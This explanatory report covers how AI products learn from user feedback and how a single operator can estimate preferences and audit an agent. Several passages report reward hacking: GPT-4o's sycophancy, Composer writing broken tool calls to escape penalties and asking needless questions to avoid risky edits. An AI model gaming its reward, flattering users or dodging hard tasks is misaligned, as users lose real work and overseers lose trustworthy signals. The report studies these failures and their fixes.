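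User feedback was therefore part of the evidence for both releasing and withdrawing the model. Timing probably explains this, since a compliment that pleases someone at first may irritate them a few days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users try new models early, and block releases over behavioural problems even when the A/B results looked good. The last promise would have changed the decision in April, because the testers' unease could then have outweighed the good A/B results.

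### User feedback after the rollback

OpenAI kept learning from users, but for GPT-5, released in August 2025, it also trained against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the score as a reward in training. On the offline test, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The A/B results are more persuasive because offline tests had missed the fault in April. The system card also describes a program that decides which model answers each request and keeps learning from signals that include users' preferences and their switches between models.

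Many users disliked the change and complained that GPT-5 was cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then made GPT-5 warmer with touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In the OpenAI forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a developer who quoted this announcement was already complaining about unwanted "Great question!" openings.

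Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, trace the problem back further than OpenAI's own account does. People involved in training GPT-4o told them that the model owed much of its popularity to head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on users' choices improved little on science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people pick the better of two models' answers. Use of ChatGPT also jumped. Engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

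Schechner and colleagues also report that in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The company told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stated that OpenAI may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding product Codex unless they opt out. The summary does not specify whether ratings still serve as a reward.

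OpenAI's remedy was to keep the signal, limit its weight and measure the known side effect separately. This only works for side effects someone has already identified. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025 but still had no test for it in the release process.

### Composer and the five-hour cycle

Composer reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains it on live use:

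1. The editor records how users respond to the current version. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. A training run adjusts all the model's weights.
3. Cursor tests the new version, partly on tasks taken from its own engineers' coding sessions.
4. If no result has become significantly worse, the new version goes out to users.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the reactions concern the version in training. Jackson and colleagues say that using older data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress.

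In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no sample sizes. It also gives no baselines, so the first two figures could be relative changes or percentage points.

A rise in the share of edits kept can also be misleading, because Composer could raise it by attempting fewer hard tasks, just as the office agent could raise its approval rate by preparing fewer budget summaries. Nothing indicates that this produced Cursor's gains, but Composer did learn two ways to avoid risky work.

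#### Broken tool calls

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call in the correct format. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then began producing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

Training can strengthen a behaviour it never scored, probably because penalties that make one action less likely make the others more likely. Suppose that on some hard tasks Composer writes a valid call 95% of the time and a broken one 5% of the time. Attempts with valid calls usually fail, and each round of penalties halves the odds of a valid call relative to a broken one. After five rounds, 63% of the calls are broken. On easy tasks valid calls earn rewards, so broken calls don't become more common there.

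Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed it.

#### Questions in place of edits

The other fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This fault was subtler because asking a question is often the right thing to do.

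If a kept edit earns +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0, then an edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking is better. A sensible reward would penalise further questions once the request was clear. In Cursor's reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward, after which the editing rate stabilised.

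*CharacterFlywheel* reports the opposite bias, against clarifying questions. Whether a product learns to ask too many questions or too few can depend on which of its actions the reward covers.

Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people who need their work done object to it, so every exploit becomes a bug report. They say this holds only if the reward captures what users want. In both of their examples it didn't, and the agent scored higher by avoiding the moments when users could object. Monitoring the editing rate revealed that the agent was asking unnecessary questions, which the rewards alone would have kept encouraging.

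Simulated training has similar faults. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale training in simulated coding sessions. During this training, the model began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal and ignoring its other tools. The developers also monitored its behaviour there and added rewards as needed.

### What the signals missed

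The three faults differ in how the reward went wrong, which determined what could repair it.

| | GPT-4o's flattery | Composer's broken calls | Composer's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signal measured | Whether users liked a reply | Users' reactions, with invalid calls discarded | Users' reactions to edits |
| What it missed | Whether the reply was sound and how it affected the user later | Tasks that ended in an invalid call | Edits that the agent should have made |
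| What caught the fault | Monitoring after release; some testers had felt unease earlier | Not reported | Monitoring of how often the agent edited |
| Repair | Return to the previous version | Count invalid calls as failures | Change the reward |

Composer's faults arose because some of its actions were neither rewarded nor penalized. Cursor could add the missing rewards and penalties without learning anything new about its users. GPT-4o's fault came from the ratings themselves, because people had approved of replies that did not serve them well. OpenAI needed a different measurement, such as the sycophancy score it later used for GPT-5.

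The April trial had enough users to expose the flattery, but it measured only their approval and usage. Someone could have found the flattery by reading a random sample of the replies and judging them for sycophancy. OpenAI later used roughly this method to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

### What carries over to one operator

The office manager's agent could develop any of these faults. If its software discards bookings that end in an error message, the agent can learn to produce errors on difficult bookings. If the manager rates completed bookings but never rates questions, a question such as "Which train would you prefer?" becomes the safest reply to every request. If the manager likes to hear that a plan is excellent, the agent can learn to call plans excellent.

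The faults are harder to notice with one operator. Even Cursor's 2.28% gain in edits kept is too small for one person to detect. If users normally keep 80% of edits and the gain is relative, the share rises to 81.8%. Detecting that rise would take about 7,300 judged edits of each version, by the formula used earlier to compare two ways of answering suppliers. At two ratings a day, the manager would need 20 years to collect them, while Cursor can do so between one version and the next.

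Large changes in behaviour are easier to detect, because counting the agent's actions requires no ratings. If the office agent begins asking questions in 30% of its tasks instead of 10%, about 60 tasks from before the change and 60 from after it are enough to detect it. At 40 actions a day, that is three days' work. The manager's software could therefore use the kind of monitoring that detected Composer's questions.

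The count doesn't show whether the questions were necessary. Cursor can run two versions side by side on thousands of similar requests, so if one asks more questions than the other, the difference comes from the version. The office agent has only one version and one stream of work, and it may be asking more questions because a new director sends vague requests.

A single operator provides too little feedback to measure how often rare harms occur. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.1 that measurements on live traffic can show how common a risk is in actual use. In October 2025 the company said that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users each week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, which is fewer than one in 800 of its more than 800 million weekly users. Whether ChatGPT contributes to such episodes is disputed, but a company with that many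 users can at least count them and check whether a new model changes the number.

A large product also has users who dislike what others enjoy. Some users found the April update uncomfortable, and user feedback was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw it. Others were strongly attached to GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the model's retirement for 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Some of them objected that the newer model lacked its warmth. If an agent's only operator has such tastes, the developer will get no complaints from other users.

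OpenAI's expert testers are the hardest safeguard to replace. They sensed a problem that the metrics had not shown, and they had neither supplied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train the model nor depended on it themselves. The office manager trains, uses and inspects the agent, and will have the same blind spots in all three roles.

The companies' feedback may become sparser, as a single operator's already is. Composer now gets a reaction within about an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. They expect the rarer feedback to be clearer, because the user will judge a finished result, as the office manager already does with bookings. Cursor can make up for rarer feedback by pooling more users, which a single manager can't do. However, it is also exploring versions of Composer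 for particular organisations, which would shrink the pool.

### The missing field report

Nobody appears to have published a field report on a modern agent trained for months on one person's feedback. Liang and colleagues tested their agents on simulated people. Cobot learned from real users for months, but it learned only which social remarks to make, and it usually had to suit everyone in the room.

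The closest recent case is the week-long trial of Coco, in which each participant's copy adapted to that person alone. Coco's model ran on a single graphics card, and its weights stayed fixed while a program rewrote its instructions based on the user's reactions. On the first day, six of the ten participants received no suggestions they rated as helpful, but all six received at least one after the instructions had adapted.

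Shao and colleagues kept the participants' screen data private, but they describe what one researcher's own copy learned in a week. By the second day, it treated a visible "TODO" as a sign that help was welcome. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" and stayed silent when the researcher was scrolling through the document. By the seventh, it had also learned that the researcher wanted help writing new text but preferred to insert checked material alone. A model trained on pooled ratings would average away this kind of personal distinction.

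It is less certain whether Coco served its users better. Its rising score came from much the same reactions it was learning from, a weakness it shares with the user trial that favoured GPT-4o. The study also had no comparison group using a non-adapting copy, and a week is too short for most changes in a person's standards to show. Shao and colleagues warn that continued adaptation may reinforce undesirable habits or fit passing behaviour too closely, and recommend letting users inspect, correct and reset what the agent has learned.

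## Estimating what the operator wants from few ratings

At sixty ratings a month, most of an agent's habits receive only a handful each. Suppose the office manager has rated four of the agent's bookings on trains before 8 a.m., one with a thumbs up and three with a thumbs down. The raw approval rate is 25%, but four ratings are too few to make that figure reliable. The agent may also have data on how other people rate such bookings, or how this manager has rated similar work. A good estimate combines all this evidence and includes a measure of its uncertainty.

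### Starting from a prior

Shrinkage pulls the average of a small sample towards a starting estimate, known as the prior. The simplest version treats the prior as a number of imaginary ratings:

estimate = (kμ + u) / (k + n)

Here μ is the approval rate in the prior, k is the number of ratings the prior is worth, and u is the number of thumbs up among n real ratings. If other users approve of 80% of early bookings and the prior is worth ten ratings, the estimate is (8 + 1) / (10 + 4), or 64%. The same model gives a 95% range of 39% to 86% for the manager's true approval rate, so the agent still can't tell whether the manager dislikes early trains.

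The right value of k depends on how much people differ. If s is the standard deviation of true approval rates across users, then

k = μ(1 − μ) / s² − 1

With μ at 80% and a spread of 12 percentage points between users, k is about 10. It rises to 43 if the spread is 6 points and falls below 2 if the spread is 25 points.

The prior can also come from the operator's own earlier ratings. When the agent starts booking hotels, the manager's ratings of train bookings show how strict the manager is, but not which hotels they like. Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, measured these two kinds of knowledge separately. Several methods used 24 past coat ratings from each of 200 shoppers, on a scale of 1 to 5, to predict how the same shoppers had rated other coats. Gupta then shuffled each shopper's past scores among the coats, which preserved how generously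 the shopper rated but removed the link to particular coats.

Predicting the middle of the scale every time was wrong by 1.24 points on average, and predicting each shopper's own average was wrong by 0.99. Ridge regression, a form of shrinkage, also used the coats' features and reduced the error to 0.91. With shuffled scores, its error was 1.13. The shopper's average alone therefore gave about three-quarters of ridge regression's improvement over the midpoint. In a similar test with films, the plain average did slightly better than ridge regression. An agent that predicts an operator's scores well may have learned mainly how generously the operator scores, which doesn't help it choose between two hotels.

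### When the prior overrides the operator

Suppose the manager would approve of only 20% of early bookings, while other users approve of 80%. On average, the estimate doesn't fall to 50% until the manager has given k real ratings. At one rating of this kind every two and a half days, that takes 25 days if k = 10 and more than three months if k = 43. Because k is largest where other users agree most, the error from shrinkage takes longest to correct for someone who dislikes what nearly everyone else likes.

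*Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) measured this trade-off in people's ratings of images. The method describes a person's taste as a set of weights on image features, and learns from other raters both the average weights and how people's weights tend to differ. A new person's ratings then move the estimate mostly in directions where other raters vary. The table shows how well the predicted order of new images matched the person's own, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. "Hard raters" are the 50 people who agreed least with the crowd.

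| Images and raters | 10 own ratings only | Prior only | Prior and 10 ratings | 100 own ratings only | Prior and 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 200 raters | 0.325 | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.606 | 0.676 |
| Photographs, hard raters | 0.246 | 0.457 | 0.473 | 0.464 | 0.524 |
| Artworks, 200 raters | 0.265 | 0.421 | 0.532 | 0.554 | 0.627 |

For photographs, ten personal ratings added almost nothing to the prior, because most people's tastes were close to the crowd's. They added much more for artworks, where tastes vary. Even for the hard raters, the prior alone did about as well as 100 of their own ratings, which the office manager would need 50 days to give. A population prior is therefore a good starting point even for many unusual people. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that the prior pulls predictions towards majority taste and works least well for people unlike any earlier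 rater.

A similar idea works for the reward models used to train language models. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes each user as a mixture of features learned from many raters, and adapts the reward model to a new user with a few dozen ranked pairs of answers.

A crude prior about what a person wants can be worse than no prior. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) simulated students who each asked 24 questions and chose between two answers written in different teaching styles. Scores ran from 0 for showing styles at random to 100 for always showing the student's two favourites. In one group of students, learning each student's preferences from scratch scored 30, while two methods that pulled every estimate towards a population average scored 23. Pulling towards an average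 helped in two other groups, with scores of 37 and 38 compared with 27 and 28 for starting from scratch. The paper's own method, which also learned how students varied around the average, scored between 44 and 48 in all three groups.

That method includes an "evidence gate", which allows it to use the prior to choose answers only while the prior predicts earlier users' choices better than learning each user separately does. In simulations of users who had nothing in common, the method did 13% worse than starting from scratch when it lacked the gate, and about as well as starting from scratch when it had the gate.

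The gate tests whether the prior suits users in general, so it wouldn't show that this office manager is an exception, but the agent can check that directly. Under the prior worth ten ratings at 80%, only about 5% of users would give three or more thumbs down in their first four ratings. Such a record is a good reason to give the prior less weight, or to ask the manager about early trains.

### Making scores comparable

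Ratings need calibration because shrinkage treats every thumbs up or score as if it meant the same thing. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that, for most of the qualities people rated, a single rating appeared to contain almost no information about the conversation, because some raters were consistently stricter than others. Once the analysis allowed for strictness, between 12% and 30% of the variation reflected real differences between conversations. One operator's good and bad days can hide real differences in the same way.

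#### Reference items

Reference items extend the idea of re-rating the March bookings. The operator rates a few pieces of past work again at intervals, mixed in with new work. For each session, the agent can compute

d = average of (today's score − usual score) over the reference items

corrected score = r − w × d

w = M / (M + E/c)

where r is the score of a new action, M is the variance due to mood, E is the variance due to noise, and c is the number of reference items. The weight w shrinks the measured offset, because the reference scores are noisy too.

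Suppose the manager rates two old emails that usually get 4.2 and 3.0, and this morning gives them 3 and 2. The average difference d is −1.1. With the values used earlier for mood and noise (M = 0.25 and E = 0.58), w is 0.46. A new booking that the manager scores 3 therefore gets a corrected score of 3 + 0.46 × 1.1, or about 3.5.

Subtracting the whole offset would give 4.1, but with two reference items, full subtraction is less accurate on average than no correction, because the noise in the measured offset has a variance of 0.29, more than the 0.25 that mood contributes. Full subtraction helps only with three or more items.

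Reference items also use up ratings. Adding three old actions a day would more than double the work of a manager who rates two, and spreading ratings over many days already averages out moods. Reference items are more useful when the manager rates a backlog in one sitting. If three of 15 ratings go to reference items, the error variance of the sitting's average falls from 0.29 to 0.16.

Over months, ratings of the reference items can also show that the operator has become stricter. The agent should subtract this change only if the ratings of all the items have moved by about the same amount, because a change in the items' order suggests that the operator wants something different.

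#### Comparisons and changing scales

Comparisons avoid the offset, because a bad mood usually doesn't change which of two drafts the manager prefers. But as Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, a comparison can't show that both drafts are poor. They also cite a study in which people found rating less effort than comparing. Comparisons mostly suit drafts and plans, because an agent can show the manager two versions of a letter but can't buy two train tickets to see which one the manager prefers.

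Kharyal and colleagues keep ratings but use only their order. Their method, R4, takes one example from each rating class, ranks the examples by the reward it currently predicts for them, and penalises the difference:

loss = average of (predicted rank − rating class)²

If three examples belong to classes 1, 2 and 0 and the method predicts 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. The method does not assume that the step from "bad" to "neutral" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "good".

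This also lets the scale change as the agent improves. Early in training, when most behaviour is poor, R4 uses several classes to separate bad from very bad. Later, R4 merges these into one low class and adds new ones at the top. For the office agent, a scale that began with "wrong day", "wrong train" and "right train" might later merge the first two into "faulty" and split the third into "acceptable" and "what I would have chosen". Without this change, nearly every booking would eventually get the top score and the ratings would stop guiding the agent. R4's mathematical guarantees assume noise-free ratings, but it also did better than an earlier rating-based method when real people rated simulated robots.

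### What several raters reveal and one cannot

None of these corrections can detect a bias that has always been there, because the usual score of a reference item already contains it. With several raters, agreement can expose such a bias. Suppose the manager, an assistant and the director all judge the same bookings as right or wrong. The manager agrees with the assistant on 74% of them and with the director on 66%, and the assistant and the director agree on 62%. If their mistakes are independent and each person errs equally often on good and bad bookings, then

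2p − 1 = √[(2 × 0.74 − 1)(2 × 0.66 − 1) / (2 × 0.62 − 1)] = 0.8

where p is how often the manager is right. That makes p 90%, and the same calculation gives 80% for the assistant and 70% for the director. Nobody needed to know which bookings were actually right, only that the raters are right more often than wrong.

The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, gives each rater separate error rates for good and bad work. It starts with a rough guess about which work is good, such as the majority vote. It then uses that guess to estimate each rater's error rates, uses those rates to weight the votes and improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the guesses stop changing.

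*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) sets out when such estimates are possible. The unknowns are the share of work that is good and each rater's chances of approving good work and of approving bad work. The table compares the number of unknowns with the number of independent proportions that the ratings provide.

| Raters | Proportions observed | Unknowns |
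|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 3 | 5 |
| Two, with work split into two groups of different quality | 6 | 6 |
| Three | 7 | 7 |

With one rater, the only observation is the overall approval rate, which equals

(share of good work × chance of approving it) + (share of bad work × chance of approving it)

An operator who approves 70% of an agent's work could be judging perfectly when 70% of the work is good, or could be approving all the good work and 40% of the bad work when only half the work is good. More ratings make the 70% estimate more precise but don't help choose between these explanations.

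#### The trainer who is always wrong

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimated the reliability of eight simulated trainers while an agent learned a small Pac-Man game. The trainers judged about a fifth of the agent's moves and were right between 20% and 90% of the time. For each move in each situation, the method repeatedly updates its estimate of a trainer's reliability C:

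C = (P × number of "right" judgements + (1 − P) × number of "wrong" judgements) / all judgements

where P is the current probability that the move was the best one. The estimates for all eight trainers converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than it did without feedback. A trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to do the opposite of what that trainer advised. When the researchers instead assumed that every trainer was 80% reliable, unreliable trainers severely harmed learning.

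The method also worked with a single trainer, but only because the game has a score. Without it, the method couldn't distinguish a good trainer praising a good move from a bad trainer praising a bad one. Suppose a trainer calls a move right eight times and wrong twice. If the move is probably the best one, judging by the score (P = 0.9), the formula gives the trainer a reliability of 74%. If it probably isn't (P = 0.1), the formula gives 26%.

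#### Two explanations for the same ratings

Most of the agent's work in an office has no such score. Suppose the manager always rates short replies to suppliers a 4 and long ones a 3.

| | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 4 | 3 |
| First explanation: real value to the manager | 4 | 3 |
| First explanation: bias | 0 | 0 |
| Second explanation: real value to the manager | 4 | 4.5 |
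| Second explanation: bias | 0 | −1.5 |

Two explanations fit all of the manager's past ratings and predict the same future ones. The first is that the manager prefers short replies. The second is that long replies look tedious on the manager's phone but contain details that prevent mistakes the manager would care about. The agent should write short replies if the first explanation is true and long ones if the second is. Only evidence other than ratings could show which is true, such as how often suppliers write back to ask for missing information.

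Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general version of this limit. They describe a person as a set of goals plus a way of turning goals into behaviour, which may include any bias. For every possible set of goals, some way of acting on them produces exactly the observed behaviour. This holds even if the observer can predict everything the person will do. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because competently pursuing a goal is about as simple to describe as incompetently pursuing its opposite. An observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they err, and these can't come from the behaviour alone.

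In an office, many assumptions about the operator are safe. The agent can assume that nobody wants a double-booked meeting room, and so treat a thumbs up for one as a mistake. But *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a person is rational can produce worse estimates of their goals than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior.

Adding a second and third rater solves the problem only when the same answer is right for all of them. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to judgements of whether AI conversations were safe, on which people legitimately disagree. The method treated the minority's view as incompetence and estimated that some groups of raters recognised safe conversations barely more often than chance. The manager's colleagues could help establish whether the agent booked the right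 train, but if they judged the tone of the manager's letters, the method would count the manager's taste as error.

With one rater, consistency is easier to check than correctness. *ARTICLE* (2024) judges annotators by whether their own labels are consistent with each other, which avoids penalizing people with unusual but coherent views. This test would miss an operator who is consistently wrong, as would asking the operator to rate the same item again.

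### A statistical learner beside the language model

Many personal agents leave the estimation to a language model, which reads notes or a log of past feedback and decides what to do. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, gave this job to a small statistical program instead. Their agents had to choose between skills, which are add-on tools such as rival services for ordering coffee. The choice has three steps:

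1. A language model assigns the request to one of ten subject areas, each with six skills.
2. A program on the user's computer picks the skill with the best score, based on this user's past feedback.
3. The language model checks whether the request names a skill. If it does, that skill replaces the program's choice.

One version of the program simply uses each skill's past success rate. The other is a bandit algorithm, which learns from the results of the options it tries, and scores each skill as

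score = predicted success + α × uncertainty

The uncertainty about a skill shrinks as feedback on it accumulates, and α sets how much weight that uncertainty gets. The program therefore sometimes tries a skill that has received little feedback, instead of settling on the first one that worked.

Gan and colleagues simulated 50 users for 500 requests each. They repeated the test with 20% of the feedback reversed, with half of it missing at random, and with every user's preferences redrawn after 250 requests. The table gives the regret, which here is the average number of wrong choices in 500 requests.

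| Agent | Clean feedback | 20% reversed | Half missing | Preferences change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with language-model check | 262.1 | 322.0 | 305.5 | 303.8 |
| Success rates with language-model check | 292.0 | 324.2 | 308.5 | 334.3 |
| Bandit alone | 279.5 | 352.9 | 325.4 | 328.9 |
| Language model with full record of successes | 339.3 | 360.3 | 355.4 | 357.2 |
| Language model with last five successes | 368.6 | 374.8 | 373.5 | 372.4 |
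| Language model without history | 373.3 | 375.7 | 375.9 | 376.6 |

Even the best agent chose wrongly more than half the time, because the simulated users picked their preferred skill at random for each request, with some skills more likely than others. The bandit with the check made 77 fewer errors than the best language model with a memory when all the feedback was correct, but only 38 fewer when a fifth of it was wrong.

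Reversed feedback did more damage than missing feedback, as the researchers' theory predicts. With 20% of ratings reversed, the program needs 2.8 times as many ratings to detect a difference between two skills, for the same reason that reversed ratings slowed the comparison of supplier replies. Losing half the ratings at random only doubles the number of requests needed. An operator like the office manager doesn't skip ratings at random, so the agent would also need inverse-probability weights or random requests.

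The language models did poorly even when they had the right statistics. Gan and colleagues put the bandit's results into the prompt in four ways, one of which told the model to pick the top skill unless the request named another. The model still chose something else for 61% to 87% of ordinary requests, although following the statistics was about three times as accurate. Two memories that summarised the user in prose did no better than no history at all. Gupta found a similar but smaller loss in the coat study, where replacing the full history with written memories raised the error of two language models by 0.08 and 0.15 points. The models in these stress tests were small, but in a separate test with clean feedback, GPT-5.2 with the full record made 316 errors, compared with 257 for the bandit.

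The advantage disappears when the request shows what the user needs. When every request described the right skill without naming it, the bandit with the check made 216 errors and a language model without any history made 36. A statistical learner is therefore useful for habits that the operator never puts into words, such as which taxi firm to call. Such habits also take time to learn. Even with half the feedback missing, each simulated user gave about 250 ratings, which the office manager would need four months to give.

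### Edits as evidence

If the manager edits a draft before sending it, the agent gets a detailed correction without any extra effort from the manager. But an edited draft is rarely perfect, since busy people fix the worst faults and leave the rest.

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, therefore assume only that the edited version is better than the draft. They measure the quality of an edit by α, the share of the possible improvement that it achieves. If a draft is worth 2 points to the manager, the best possible letter 5 and the edited version 3.5, α is 0.5. They proved a limit on how far the agent's drafts fall short of the best ones on average:

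average shortfall ≤ (average error in the edits + average error of the learning method) / α

Halving the share of faults that the manager fixes doubles this limit but doesn't prevent learning. In tests on three writing tasks with simulated feedback, models learned faster from edits than from choices between two of their own answers, even when the edits were small or noisy. An edit can show the model a better answer than any it would have written, which ranking its own answers can't do.

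A learning method can use one edit to train an agent to prefer the edited version to the draft, to imitate the edited version, or to reduce how much editing its drafts need. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) proves that these approaches have different strengths depending on the user and the data, and finds that combining all three outperformed each one alone.

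Edits can also improve an agent without changing its weights. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues) introduces CIPHER, which turns an edit into a short description of the user's preferences, such as "informal, short, no closing". Before writing a new text, CIPHER retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past tasks and combines them. The operator can read and correct these descriptions. In tests with users simulated by GPT-4, CIPHER's summaries and emails both needed less editing than those of the other methods compared.

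CIPHER measures an edit by the number of words or parts of words that change. If the number is below a threshold, it treats the existing description as correct and keeps it. This stops it learning from trivial changes, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" may prevent a missed meeting, even though it changes fewer words than polishing a greeting might. The office agent should check dates, names and amounts separately, however small the edit.

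Edits are also limited by coming from a single rater. A manager who cuts every second paragraph may want short letters, or may be deleting details that suppliers need. The manager also can't edit work they never see as a draft, such as a filed invoice.

### Acting on weak evidence

With an estimate of 64% and a range of 39% to 86%, the agent must still decide whether to keep booking early trains. Adjusting in small steps limits the damage if it is wrong. With a prior worth ten ratings, a first thumbs down lowers the estimate from 80% to 73%, while a raw average would fall to zero. The steps get smaller as ratings accumulate, so the agent should set a minimum step size if the manager's wishes may change.

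Requiring a minimum number of ratings keeps the agent from reacting to a single bad morning. Suppose the agent reconsiders a booking habit only after at least three thumbs down in four ratings. If the manager approves of 80% of such bookings, four ratings will trigger a reconsideration by chance about 3% of the time. If the manager approves of only 20%, they will trigger one 82% of the time. The ratings should come from different days, because four from one sitting carry less information than four independent ones.

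With the same prior, the agent would need 12 thumbs down in a row to be 90% confident that the manager disapproves of most early bookings. At one such rating every two and a half days, that would take a month, and the agent would book unwanted trains throughout. It should therefore ask a question such as "Should I stop booking trains before eight?" once three out of four ratings are thumbs down.

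The choice of questions matters when the manager will answer only a few. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) represents each new user by a small set of weights. At each step, the user compares two answers chosen to reduce uncertainty about those weights. An office agent could likewise skip questions whose answers it can already predict, and ask about early trains before email greetings.

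Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on the cost of a mistake. If the answer would prevent the mistake, the agent should ask when

chance of a mistake > cost of the question / cost of the mistake

Suppose a question takes the manager half a minute. If booking the wrong train would waste 30 minutes of the manager's time, the agent should ask unless it is more than 98% sure of its choice. If a wrong greeting takes one minute to fix, the agent should ask only when its choice is more likely wrong than right. The reward must include a penalty for the time questions take, or the agent may learn to ask about everything, as Composer began to do with risky edits.

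## Checking the ratings and the agent's work

An audit checks the agent's work, or the ratings, against evidence that does not come from the ordinary ratings. Training pushes the ratings up, so a higher approval rate may show only that the agent learned to win approval. Training never rewarded the agent for what the railway's own records contain, so an auditor can use those records to check whether the bookings exist. This works only as long as audit results stay out of the reward. The office manager should still correct any fault an audit finds, but should then judge the agent on newly drawn actions.

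In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations between AI customer-service agents and simulated customers without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. They found 40 of the conversations satisfying (at least 5 out of 7), but the agent had failed in 23 of those (57.5%). The failure rate across all 150 was nearly the same, at 57.3%, so the raters' satisfaction did not indicate whether the agent had completed the task.

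### Inspecting actions drawn at random

Software can pick some of the agent's past actions at random for the manager to inspect using the complete log, which includes the original request, every tool call and what each tool returned. The random rating requests described earlier measure how much the manager likes what they can see. During an inspection, the manager judges whether the action was right, and can find the invoice in the wrong folder or the error message behind the agent's "all booked".

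If a share p of all actions is faulty, the chance that n randomly drawn actions contain no fault is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true fault rate p were 5%, the chance of finding no faults in n = 59 inspected actions would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and a higher fault rate would make it smaller still. An audit that finds no faults in 59 actions therefore supports a fault rate below 5% with 95% confidence. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the general formula, n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p), which is close to n ≈ 3/p. The table assumes that each inspection takes five minutes.

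| Fault rate to rule out | Clean actions needed | Time at two inspections a day | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 15 days | 2.5 hours |
| 5% or more | 59 | 30 days | 5 hours |
| 1% or more | 299 | 5 months | 25 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4 years | 250 hours |

Financial auditors use similar sample sizes. An audit guide from HUD, the US housing department, sets a minimum sample of 65 for important items when the auditor can tolerate a 5% error rate and expects to find no errors.

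For the office manager, 59 inspections would use up a month's rating time. The manager could instead draw all 59 from last week's 280 actions and have an answer after five hours of work. Either way, the result applies only to the period sampled. If the agent's method of booking trains changed in the third week, finding no problems in the month's sample would be weak evidence about the latest version.

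Many decent agents would fail this audit. An agent that makes mistakes in 2% of its actions has only a 30% chance of completing 59 without one. If the audit finds one mistake among the 59, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 7.8%. An audit that allows for one mistake needs 93 actions to rule out an error rate of 5%. These calculations require the manager to fix the number of actions beforehand. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the figure of 2,995 for a program that detects AI-written text, warns that an auditor who decides when to stop by looking at the results needs a different calculation.

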